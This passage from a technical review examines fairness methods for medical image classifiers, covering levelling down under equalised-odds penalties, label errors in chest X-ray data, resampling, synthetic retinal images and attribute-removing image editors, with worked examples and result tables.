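MeanMatch is the easiest to follow. Its penalty compares the average score of each group's ill patients with the average for all ill patients, and does the same for healthy patients. The weight λ determines how much a disparity counts relative to a prediction error. When λ is zero, all three methods are the same as balancing.

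Suppose ill patients average a disease score of 0.7 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and healthy patients average 0.2 in both. Detecting more of the disease in group B would reduce the penalty, but the network may not be able to do that. It can always reduce the penalty by pulling every score towards a common value. If it moves all scores halfway to 0.3, the ill patients' averages become 0.5 and 0.4, which halves the gap without improving anyone's diagnosis. If it gives everyone a score of 0.3, the penalty disappears.

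Zhang and colleagues raised λ in steps, up to 100, to equalise error rates between ethnicities. At high values, all three methods achieved equalised odds, closing the gaps in missed disease and false alarms, but AUROC fell sharply and calibration worsened. No group gained at any value of λ. When a group's rate of missed disease fell, its rate of false alarms rose, and vice versa. The fall in AUROC means that the networks also became worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones, because pulling scores together would damage calibration but leave the ranking of patients intact.

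This loss is larger than theory requires. Dutta and colleagues proved that equal error rates can make a classifier less accurate for at least one group, but here every group did worse. Balancing Pareto-dominated the heavily penalised models, with lower risk for every group, so at least part of the loss came from the methods rather than the patients' data. Separate thresholds for each group would have left the model's ranking of patients unchanged, but the benchmark did not include post-processing methods like this.

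The result also depends on which λ a developer picks. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings by the AUROC of the worst-served group. This led to low penalties, and the resulting models did little harm but barely narrowed the gaps. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) reports a similar result on CheXpert. In its setup, one network reconstructs an image before another classifies it, and raising an equalised-odds penalty hardly changed AUROC and did little to improve fairness.

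Poor calibration also makes a model harder for doctors to use, because a guideline's risk threshold may correspond to different real risks in different groups. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour using the model with the most accurate risk estimates and applying one threshold to everyone. They add that some gaps may be clinically justified, because older patients often have several illnesses and their X-rays can be harder to read.

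### An audit of the labels

All these results depend on labels that a rule-based program, the CheXpert labeller, extracted from radiologists' written reports. To check the labels, a radiologist on the team read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the program had labelled No Finding, about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The radiologist saw only the text, without the X-ray or any other information about the patient.

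The label was correct for 64.1% of the 1,200 reports, and the remaining roughly 430 described something abnormal. Label accuracy differed significantly by age but not by sex or ethnicity. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40, the same pattern as in the models' performance.

Wrong labels can create a disparity on their own. Suppose a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one 90% of the time in both young and old patients. Suppose also that the No Finding label is right for 75% of the young and 50% of the old, that its errors are random, and that every label of disease is correct. When the "healthy" patient in a comparison is really ill, the model can do no better than chance, so its measured AUROC is

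0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80 for young patients, and

0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.70 for old patients.

The model works equally well for both groups, but a fairness study would report a 10-point gap in AUROC because of an error in the records. A developer who closed the gap by lowering the AUROC for young patients would harm them.

The same arithmetic suggests that the measured loss of accuracy from debiasing may be too small. If labels are right 64.1% of the time, a true fall in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85 would be measured as a fall from 0.79 to 0.72, which hides about a third of the loss. This assumes random errors. If the program tends to overlook particular kinds of abnormality, a model can learn the same mistakes and score well for repeating them, and the measured loss could then be too small or too large.

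Label errors are a more convincing explanation for the age gap than for the harm caused by high penalties, because the penalty experiment compared ethnicities and the audit found no significant difference in label quality between them. With about 400 reports for each ethnicity, though, the audit could have missed a small difference. It also did not check reports that the program had labelled as showing disease, and a radiologist who reads only the text cannot find an abnormality that the original radiologist missed. Older patients' reports may simply be harder for anyone to classify.

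Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's scores with outcomes that hospitals record more reliably, using 42,877 X-rays taken during hospital stays. Calibration was similar in every group when measured against the No Finding labels, but it differed by age when measured against length of stay. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a healthy X-ray, those in the "other" ethnic group were more likely to die in hospital. These results show that agreement with the labels can hide differences between groups. They don't prove that the labels are biased, because deaths and long stays have many causes besides what an X-ray shows.

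Later work still uses the No Finding label. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) tested a newer type of model on MIMIC-CXR and found that its rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Given the audit, it is hard to know how much of that gap comes from the model and how much from the labels.

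### The same pattern in other images

Results are similar for other kinds of medical images. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven algorithms on ten datasets, training more than 7,000 models, and found none significantly better than ordinary training. The datasets included skin photographs, eye images, CT scans and brain MRI as well as both X-ray collections. The algorithms ranged from resampling and adversarial training to methods meant to separate signs of disease from signs of the patient's group.

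A method that was not significantly better could still have been modestly better, because the smallest dataset had 110 scans and three others had fewer than 500. But the benchmark was broad enough that a large, dependable benefit should have shown up.

What did make a difference was the rule for choosing among trained models. Zong and colleagues compared three rules:

- Choose the model with the best overall performance, which tends to favour the largest group.
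- Choose the model on the Pareto front of group AUROCs whose worst-served group does best.
- Take the highest AUROC that any model achieved for each group, and choose the model closest to that combination.

If the best result for men were 0.90 in one model and the best for women were 0.86 in another, the third rule would select the model whose results came closest to that pair, even if no model reached both. Zong and colleagues found that the choice of rule can noticeably change results for the worst-served group. A study that applies one rule to its own method and another to competing methods can therefore make its own look fairer than it is.

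Zietlow and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion about images in general in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022). According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, most of the fairness methods Zietlow's team tested improved equal opportunity by reducing average sensitivity in every group. The resulting classifiers were Pareto inefficient, because another available model performed better for every group.

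They also found a likely cause, which is that none of the published methods they examined had measured error rates on held-out data. A large network can fit its training images perfectly, leaving no training error in any group and so no gap to correct. The gap appears only with new patients. A fairness constraint based on training errors can then do little except make the model worse in general, which may narrow the gap by accident. This may also have contributed to the losses on chest X-rays, although Zhang and colleagues limited the problem by ending training once results on separate validation patients stopped improving.

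### Whether levelling down can be justified

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a lung cancer prediction system that underestimates the risk for Black patients. The developer first flags more borderline Black patients as "high risk", until finding one more cancer would mean too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it only by levelling down, which here means moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk".

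They have four objections to that last step:

- It harms patients for no purpose in a field where accurate diagnosis is valuable in itself.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, and can stigmatise them and weaken solidarity between groups.
- It wastes an opportunity to reduce real inequality, for example through better data or access to care, which is what equality law is meant to achieve.
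- It conflicts with most theories of how to distribute benefits fairly, including those that give priority to the worst off or guarantee everyone a minimum.

The harm is easy to overlook because standard reports reduce the groups' results to a single gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on non-medical data. Both toolkits narrowed the gap by improving results for one group and worsening them for the other, but the default reports showed only that the gap had shrunk. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't prove the losses were avoidable.

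Philosophers have argued about levelling down for decades. Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality. They can say that if a hospital withdrew a cancer test that saved lives in two groups but worked better for one, things would be better in one respect and much worse overall. Withdrawing the test would be an improvement if equality were all that mattered, but few egalitarians believe that it is. Their defence of equality is coherent, but it gives a hospital no reason to level down.

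The argument for parity is strongest when care is scarce. Zong and colleagues give the example of allocating limited intensive-care beds. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds, and two groups each have 100 patients who need one. If the hospital uses a model that detects severe illness more easily in group A, that group might get 60 beds and group B 40. Equalising sensitivity would give each group 50. Group B would gain the ten beds that group A lost, so this isn't levelling down.

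Zong and colleagues recommend group fairness for rationing problems and minimax fairness for diagnosis, which seems right. An X-ray model could be used for either. If it diagnoses each patient separately, making it worse for group A does not help group B. If it decides whose X-ray a radiologist reads first, moving one patient up the queue moves another down, and a gap in sensitivity means that one group waits longer.

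Requiring a model to work equally well for everyone before a hospital may use it also gives the hospital a strong reason to pay for better data on the worse-served group. But while the hospital collects those data, patients in both groups go without diagnoses that the model could have made. Requiring a minimum standard for every group would create much the same pressure without forcing the hospital to worsen results for anyone.

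### Whether newer methods avoid it

A smaller gap between groups is, on its own, poor evidence that a debiasing method has worked. In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) point out that a developer can shrink any gap by replacing some of the model's answers with coin tosses. If sensitivity is 90% in one group and 70% in another, tossing a coin for a random half of the patients lowers it to 70% and 60%, which halves the gap. They recommend publishing both average performance and the results for each group, so that readers can see whether a method does better than coin tosses would.

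#### A penalty that equal scores cannot satisfy

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, changed the penalty so that pulling scores together no longer works. In each batch of images, their method finds the group whose ill patients have the lowest average score. It then calculates a margin,

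log Σ exp(s_healthy) + log Σ exp(−s_ill),

where s is the network's raw score, the first sum covers all healthy patients and the second covers ill patients in that group. The first term is close to the highest score among healthy patients, and the second is close to minus the lowest score among the group's ill patients. The margin is therefore positive when a healthy patient outscores an ill one, and the network pays a penalty until it separates them. A second margin does the same for the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score.

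If every patient has the same score, the scores cancel out and the margin is the logarithm of the number of healthy-ill patient pairs. This is positive whenever there is more than one pair, so a network that cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones still incurs a penalty, whereas its penalty under MeanMatch would be zero.

Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 82,282 MIMIC-CXR images, with three conditions: fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and partial lung collapse. The table shows their disparity measure, which is zero under equalised odds, and the change in AUROC from the 0.749 achieved with ordinary training.

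| Training method | Disparity by age | By ethnicity | By sex | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.335 | 0.316 | 0.112 | – |
| GroupDRO | 0.201 | 0.226 | 0.062 | −0.008 |
| JTT | 0.192 | 0.220 | 0.055 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.044 | −0.010 |
| New penalty | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.054 | −0.007 |

On average, the new penalty halved the disparity and lowered AUROC by less than a point, a loss hardly larger than its margin of error. It easily passes the coin-toss test, since giving random scores to 1.4% of patients would have lowered AUROC as much and left the gaps almost unchanged. In a separate test on glaucoma images, stronger penalties narrowed the gaps further but also reduced AUROC, so the trade-off remains.

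Whether any group lost is harder to say, because the paper gives no sensitivity or false-alarm rate for individual groups. Its measure of disparity is also based on ratios:

1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity / highest sensitivity + lowest false-alarm rate / highest false-alarm rate).

Suppose two groups have sensitivities of 60% and 80% and false-alarm rates of 20% and 30%, for a disparity of 0.29. Lowering the threshold for everyone might raise the sensitivities to 80% and 90% and the false-alarm rates to 40% and 50%. The disparity would fall to 0.16, even though the model had not improved and more healthy patients in both groups would be flagged. Kurian and colleagues set a new threshold for each trained model, so some of the improvement in disparity could have come from flagging more patients.

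GroupDRO, JTT and adversarial training also did much better here than in the 2022 benchmark, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Kurian and colleagues included only patients with at least one of the three conditions, so a patient without an enlarged heart always had one of the other two. They also left out plain balancing, which no method beat in 2022.

#### Spreading the evidence across the network

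Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026), in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*, looked for the cause of the gaps inside the network. In a model trained on skin images, the units that responded most strongly to disease also responded to older and male patients, whether or not they were ill. That raised these patients' scores and made disease in young women easier to miss.

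Their method discourages the network from relying on a few units. It calculates each unit's average activity, giving more weight to patients the model considers ill, and penalises the variance of those averages. If two units average 9 and 1, the variance is 16; if both average 5, it is zero. Training doesn't require data on the patients' sex, age or ethnicity.

On the HAM10000 skin images, the gap in sensitivity fell from 10.8 points to 0.9 between age groups and from 12.0 to 0.7 between the sexes, while AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.903. The gap in false-alarm rate between age groups fell only from 12.8 points to 12.3, so the model came close to equal opportunity but not to equalised odds.

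The results for glaucoma were less encouraging. AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.817. The gap in false alarms between age groups shrank from 12.7 points to 1.8, but the gap between the sexes grew from 2.2 to 4.8. Shoby and colleagues suggest that, with only 3,300 images, the penalty suppressed units that carried information about the disease. They publish only the gaps between groups, so we can't tell whether the skin result came from gains for the worse-served patients or losses for the better-served ones.

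Other training methods have had similarly mixed results. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* narrowed gaps between groups defined by both age and sex on MIMIC-CXR with comparable AUROC, but AUROC fell on COVID-19 images. *MultiFair* (2025), tested partly on CheXpert, improved AUROC within groups, but its gaps in error rates, which it was not designed to minimise, were not always the smallest.

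#### The framework in the August 2026 report

Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026), a news report from August, called the trade-off between fairness and accuracy a myth. It described *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* by Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), which has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. That study covers skin cancer and glaucoma, not chest X-rays, and its lead author is not the Zhang behind the chest X-ray benchmark.

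The groups, such as women under 40, combine several attributes. Averages for women or for young people can hide worse results for young women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found, for instance, that X-ray models missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

The models match images to written diagnoses. For each patient, the method, CMAC-MMD, measures how much better the image matches the correct diagnosis than the most similar wrong one. It then penalises differences between groups in the distribution of this margin, using the same statistic as MMDMatch. The formula allows levelling down, since reducing the margins of the better-served group would also lower the penalty. Checking whether this happened requires the results, and the researchers published missed cases for every group. The table gives those for skin cancer.

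| Patients | Cancers | Missed, ordinary training | Missed, CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 40 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Women 41–60 | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Women over 60 | 67 | 12 | 9 |
| Men up to 40 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Men 41–60 | 66 | 10 | 9 |
| Men over 60 | 170 | 28 | 21 |
| All | 379 | 64 | 46 |

Results improved for every group, and overall AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. This is the clearest case of levelling up among the newer methods, and it shows that ordinary training had left room for improvement in all groups.

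The reported drop in the sensitivity gap is less reliable. The paper reports that the largest difference in sensitivity fell from 50 points to 26, but the counts in the table give a fall from 28 points to 20. There were only eight cancers among the youngest men, so each missed case changes that group's sensitivity by 12.5 points. CMAC-MMD also has only a small advantage over simpler methods. Reweighting the training data by group reached the same AUROC of 0.97 with a reported gap of 28 points, two more than CMAC-MMD.

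For glaucoma, CMAC-MMD reduced missed cases from 549 to 521 out of 721. Detection again improved in every group, by one to nine patients, but the model still missed 72% of cases. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.72, which was not statistically significant. The reported gap in sensitivity fell from 41 points to 31, but the published counts suggest that it grew slightly, from 30 points to 32. White women up to 60 remained the worst served, with 34 of their 37 cases missed.

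## Changing the training data: rebalancing, new patients and synthetic images

Pre-processing changes the data a network learns from, whereas the penalties that badly degraded chest X-ray models changed how the network learned. A developer can collect data from more patients in the worse-served group, sample that group's existing patients more often, generate synthetic images of such patients, or edit images to hide which group a patient belongs to.

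Adding data from new patients comes closest to reconciling fairness with accuracy. In one X-ray experiment, replacing half the men in a training set with women improved diagnosis for women without measurably worsening it for men. Rebalancing and synthetic images are cheaper but have worked less well, probably because they mostly rework data the hospital already has.

### Three sources of error

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts. In principle, a hospital could train the same kind of model many times, each on a different sample of patients.

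- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because patients with the same data don't all have the same outcome.
- Bias is the error from the gap between the best possible prediction and the average prediction of all those models. (This is the statistical meaning of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.)
- Variance is the error from the scatter of the individual models around their average.

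For squared error, the three parts simply add up. Writing N, B and V for their averages over a group's patients, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

Suppose a patient's data imply a 30% chance of disease. Half of the trained models predict 20% and the other half 60%, so their average is 40%. The noise is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the bias is (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04, which add up to an expected error of 0.26.

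Chen and colleagues prove a similar formula for yes-or-no decisions, including missed cases and false alarms. The parts of this formula need weights because scatter isn't always harmful. When most of the models give the wrong answer, scatter means that a few give the right one.

The table shows two made-up groups, with far fewer patients in group B.

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | What can reduce it |
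|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.13 | New measurements |
| Bias | 0.01 | 0.01 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.06 | More patients |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.20 | |

If variance is inversely proportional to the number of patients, collecting four times as many from group B would cut its variance to 0.015 and its total error to 0.155. The gap would shrink from 0.08 to 0.035, with no loss of accuracy for group A. But even with unlimited patients, group B's error would not fall below 0.14. Reducing the noise requires a measurement that adds new information about the disease, as in Dutta and colleagues' third theorem.

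Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected errors for both only with extra information, or with more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. For example, adding random errors to predictions for the group with the lower error would close the gap by raising that group's variance. They call such randomisation unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring the severity of an illness.

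In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish between a model performing worse in a group than it could and the task being harder in that group. They argue that improving performance in the worse-served group may therefore require better data as well as more data.

#### Estimating what more patients would do

A developer can estimate the benefit of more patients before collecting any. The method is to train the model on larger and larger samples of the existing data and fit a curve to each group's error,

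error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of patients and α, β and δ are constants. The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ is the error that would remain with unlimited patients.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding more people to the training data, using US income records and a model that had to identify high earners. With 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners missed was 40% smaller. The fitted curves suggested that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in the share missed and 8 points in the false-positive rate. The false-positive gap was already about 8 points in their main test, so adding people would probably not have narrowed it.

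Their hospital data were clinical notes from 25,879 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, the collection that Martinez and colleagues later used. A simple model predicted which patients would die, with an AUROC of 0.81. Its error differed significantly between five ethnic groups. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for White patients, so a shortage of patients cannot explain the pattern. Death rates cannot explain it either, because Hispanic and Black patients had very different errors despite similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%).

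Training on more patients narrowed some of the gaps between groups while reducing the error in every group. Chen and colleagues sorted the notes by topic to see where the remaining gaps were. Error rates across ethnic groups ranged from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among heart patients. A hospital could use such results to decide which patients need an extra test. The study did not add any tests, so its evidence that extra tests can close a gap is theoretical.

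### More women in the training set

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, tested the effect of a training set's sex ratio. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and trained networks to detect 14 diseases. The share of women in the training set was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They kept the total number of images and the number of cases of each disease in men and women constant, so neither could explain a difference in results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

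A network trained on one sex was worse at ranking patients of the other. When one sex made up only 25% of the training set, the average AUROC for that sex was still significantly lower than with equal numbers of men and women. But a network trained on equal numbers did about as well for each sex as one trained on that sex alone.

Moving from an all-male training set to a balanced one raised the AUROC for women and left it about the same for men, even though the network was trained on half as many men. This is probably because the network also learns something about disease in men from women's X-rays. The pattern held in a second collection, CheXpert, and with two other types of network. The AUROC for men may still have changed by an amount too small to reach significance, but this result comes about as close as any in the imaging studies to improving fairness without reducing accuracy for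 either group.

Sex imbalance is unlikely to be the main reason why X-ray models trained on the NIH and CheXpert collections serve women worse. Women account for 43.5% of the images in the NIH collection and about 40% of the patients in CheXpert, well above the 25% at which Larrazabal and colleagues found harm. Groups with a much smaller share, such as Black patients in CheXpert, may benefit more from rebalancing.

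Collecting data from such patients is slow. Ricci Lara and colleagues point out that patients must consent to research use of their data, specialists must label every case, and there may be too few cases of a rare disease.

### Resampling the patients a hospital already has

Resampling and reweighting have much the same effect on training, and neither adds any information about the disease. Resampling uses some patients' data more often than others', while reweighting leaves the sample unchanged but counts the model's errors on those patients more heavily.

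Suppose group B has 50 patients, 10 of whom are ill. The estimated prevalence is 20%, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Copying each record nine times brings the total to 500, but the standard error is still 5.7 points because the records describe the same 50 people. With 500 different patients, it would be 1.8 points.

Resampling can still help if the model fits group B poorly because that group contributes little to the total error. However, improving group B's results this way usually worsens group A's, whereas adding new patients can improve both. This may be why balancing is hard to outperform on chest X-rays but still leaves large gaps between groups.

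Rocha and Krohling (2026), in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, measured how resampling affects skin-cancer diagnosis. They used three collections of 913 to 1,474 lesions each, from Brazil, Argentina and the United States. Their classifiers combined a neural network's analysis of the photograph with clinical data such as age and lesion size.

One resampling method calculates how many patients each combination of group and diagnosis would contain if diagnosis were unrelated to group. In a set of 1,000 patients with 200 in group B and 300 ill, group B would contain 200 × 300 / 1,000 = 60 ill patients. If it has only 30, the method adds 30 records of ill patients to the group and removes 30 of healthy patients, which raises group B's prevalence in the training data from 15% to 30%. If the disease is in fact rarer in group B, the model will learn to overestimate that group's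 risk.

The table compares this with a post-processing method that adjusts the trained model's outputs until it flags a similar share of each group. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. All results are for the neural-network classifier.

| Collection | Measure | No treatment | Resampling | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Balanced accuracy | 83.7% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
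| | Sensitivity gap, by sex | 8.3 points | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| | Sensitivity gap, by skin tone | 19.5 points | 19.8 | 8.4 |
| Argentina | Balanced accuracy | 83.9% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| | Sensitivity gap, by sex | 13.7 points | 12.3 | 8.6 |
| United States | Balanced accuracy | 68.9% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| | Sensitivity gap, by sex | 5.3 points | 5.7 | 8.5 |

Resampling changed balanced accuracy by less than half a point and slightly widened the sensitivity gap in three of the four comparisons. Post-processing narrowed the gap in Brazil and Argentina but lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 and 4.7 points. In the US data, it did not reduce accuracy but widened the gap. This can happen because the method targets demographic parity, which doesn't require equal sensitivity.

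Rocha and Krohling recommend post-processing because it was part of the top-ranked combination in every collection. But their ranking weights all measures equally, and two of the four fairness measures compare the share of each group that the model flags, which favours a method designed to equalise that share. They also report the gaps between groups but not each group's sensitivity. This is a serious omission in a study of cancer diagnosis, because readers cannot tell whether the worse-served patients gained or the better-served ones lost.

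### Synthetic images

Resampling has nothing to copy if the training data contain no ill patients from a group. Burlina, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Diagnostics*, created this situation on purpose. They trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, at a stage that needs a referral. The training data included healthy eyes from lighter- and darker-skinned people but diseased eyes from lighter-skinned people only.

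The images had no record of ethnicity, so a clinician labelled 1,555 of them based on the retina's pigment, blood vessels and optic disc, and a second network extended those labels to the rest. The test set had 100 diseased and 100 healthy eyes from each group, all labelled by the clinician.

The ordinary model was right for 73.0% of lighter-skinned patients and 60.5% of darker-skinned patients. It found 85 of the 100 diseased eyes in the lighter-skinned group but only 35 in the darker-skinned group. Every dark retina in its training data was healthy, so it probably learned to treat dark pigment as a sign of health.

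To fill the gap, Burlina and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, which learns to turn a list of numbers, w, into a realistic image. Changing w changes the image. Their method has four steps.

1. Generate about 120,000 retinal images and select 10,660 that the ordinary model classifies as diseased.
2. Train a classifier to estimate from w the probability y(w) that the retina belongs to a darker-skinned person.
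3. Raise that probability in small steps, using w ← w − η∇J. Here J = (1 − y(w))², ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. The aim is to change the pigment without altering the blood vessels or the damage.
4. Add the new images to the training set as diseased eyes from darker-skinned people.

They also tried the reverse, which was to start with darker-skinned retinas and add signs of disease.

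| Training data | Accuracy, lighter skin (sensitivity, specificity) | Accuracy, darker skin (sensitivity, specificity) | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.0% (85%, 61%) | 60.5% (35%, 86%) | 12.5 points |
| With pigment changed | 78.5% (74%, 83%) | 71.0% (56%, 86%) | 7.5 points |
| With disease added | 72.0% (78%, 66%) | 71.5% (58%, 85%) | 0.5 points |

Accuracy clearly improved for darker-skinned patients, the worse-served group, rising by about 11 points with either method. For lighter-skinned patients, it rose by 5.5 points with the method that changed pigment and fell by one point with the method that added disease, but both of these changes are within the margin of error.

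The abstract gives just the half-point gap from adding disease. Compared with changing pigment, adding disease led to only one more correct classification among 200 darker-skinned patients, and 13 fewer among lighter-skinned patients. Measured by accuracy, the gap is smaller almost entirely because results were worse for lighter-skinned patients, the better-served group.

Among lighter-skinned patients, however, sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes that the model found) fell by 11 points when the method changed pigment and by 7 when it added disease. If one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, adding disease is the better method for both groups, but lighter-skinned patients still do worse than under the original model.

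Part of this loss may come from a change in the mix of diseased and healthy eyes rather than from the synthetic images. The original training set had twice as many diseased as healthy eyes from lighter-skinned people, while the new one had equal numbers, which would make the network less likely to flag disease in that group. Burlina and colleagues report that the ROC curves for lighter-skinned patients largely overlap, so a lower threshold might recover many of the missed cases.

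The gain for darker-skinned patients was smaller in a much larger test. On 6,291 other diseased eyes from that group, sensitivity rose from 38% to 53% with changed pigment and to 50% with added disease, so the model still missed about half of the cases.

#### What the generator doesn't know

Synthetic images can teach a network something that copies of existing images can't, because they add an assumption about how disease looks. Painting damage from a lighter-skinned person's retina onto a darker retina assumes that the disease looks the same in both. If it does, the network learns to recognise the damage against a background it would otherwise have associated with health.

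The generator cannot detect cases where this isn't true. Burlina and colleagues trained their generator on the same incomplete data as the ordinary model, then used that model to decide which generated eyes counted as diseased. If that model missed some forms of damage, the new training images would have lacked them too. The images also had visible flaws, because the method mostly darkened the pigment and did less to reproduce the other features the clinician had used, such as wider blood vessels. The team had built this more controlled method because general-purpose generators sometimes draw blood vessels that no real eye would have.

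Later work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used them to create training images of under-represented conditions and groups, because expert labelling can be too expensive and some conditions are too rare to provide enough real images. They tested the approach on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Diagnosis became more accurate in under-represented groups, especially on images that differed from the training data. This doesn't rule out a small loss of accuracy for the better-served groups.

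Synthetic images can also help with rare diagnoses, which is a different problem from unequal results between patient groups. According to The Ophthalmologist's *synthetic data real diagnostic gains*, adding them to an eye-disease model's training data raised the AUROC for early glaucoma from 0.860 to 0.927. The article also warns that synthetic images can differ from real ones in colour and in the position of the damage, and that the data used to generate them lack diversity. A generator trained mostly on one population could add thousands of images of early glaucoma without improving the model for other populations.

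### Removing signs of age and sex

A developer can also edit existing images so that they no longer reveal a patient's group. *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) tested this on the NIH X-rays. Its editor redraws each image at a chosen strength, where 0 leaves the image unchanged, 1 gives the patient the appearance of the other sex or age group, and 0.5 is meant to be neutral.

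A separate network could still detect sex and age from the neutral images, though less accurately. Its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.83 for sex and from 0.94 to 0.80 for whether a patient was over 60. Removing sex also lowered the average diagnostic AUROC over 15 labels from 0.802 to 0.776, and removing age lowered it to 0.762.

The table shows how this affected the groups. "Older editor" is an earlier design that Solomon and colleagues retrained for comparison. Each figure is the median over the 15 labels.

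| Training images | Worst-served sex, AUROC | Gap between sexes | Worst-served age group, AUROC | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.760 | 0.031 | 0.731 | 0.052 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.749 | 0.030 | 0.737 | 0.049 |
| New editor | 0.746 | 0.026 | 0.698 | 0.053 |
| Older editor | 0.486 | 0.022 | 0.490 | 0.019 |

Across the study's six strategies, including no treatment, the spread of AUROC between groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.32), but the AUROC of the worst-served group did. The older editor produced the smallest gaps, although its diagnoses were no better than chance.

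With the new editor, the gap between the sexes narrowed by half a point while the worse-served sex lost 1.4 points. The better-served sex must therefore have lost about two points, though medians don't add up exactly. In the age comparison, both groups lost about three points and the gap stayed the same. Solomon and colleagues call the trade-off favourable, but the group figures look like mild levelling down.

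The older editor's collapse was probably caused by a fault in the retraining or testing rather than by the removal of sex and age. The editor barely changed the images, and the separate network could still recognise sex almost perfectly, so the signs of disease should have survived. The editor's original developers reported an AUROC of 0.776 for the worst-served sex and a gap of only 0.006. The new study used one collection and a single random starting point for its editor, so it can't show which result is typical.

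#### When age is also evidence of disease

Even a perfect image editor could reduce accuracy, because the risk of many diseases depends on age and sex. In MIMIC-CXR, 24.0% of images from patients aged 60 and over show an enlarged heart, compared with 15.3% of images from younger patients.

Suppose an X-ray contains a faint sign that is three times as common in people with an enlarged heart as in people without one, whatever their age. The chance of an enlarged heart is 49% for an older patient with this sign and 35% for a younger one. A model that can't tell their ages would give both about 44%, which is too low for the older patient and too high for the younger one. These errors occur because age is useful evidence that the model no longer has. A hospital could avoid them by giving the model the patient's age separately, but that would defeat the purpose of hiding it.

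In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) change the training data to resemble an imagined world in which the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. They show that fairness and accuracy are compatible in that world, as are fairness criteria that normally conflict.

Like Dutta and colleagues' ideal data, the imagined world may not match a hospital's real patients. The causal approach makes more sense when the attribute affects the records but not the disease, for instance when doctors order fewer tests for one group.

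### Wrong labels survive rebalancing

Sampling a group more often also repeats the mistakes in its records. In the made-up hospital from Blum and Stangl's result, doctors had recorded half of group B's 500 ill patients as healthy. Doubling that group's records would produce 500 recorded cases and 500 hidden ones, so a model would learn the same wrong lesson with more confidence. (Giving extra weight to the recorded cases alone can correct this, but only under the strict assumptions of that result.)

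Rebalancing can even do harm if the group sampled more often has less accurate labels. When Zhang and colleagues audited labels in MIMIC-CXR, the "No Finding" label was least accurate for patients over 80. A developer who sampled those patients more often to close the age gap would also give more weight to the least reliable labels. Adding new patients creates the same problem if the same program labels their X-rays, and synthetic images are also unreliable training data if their labels are wrong.

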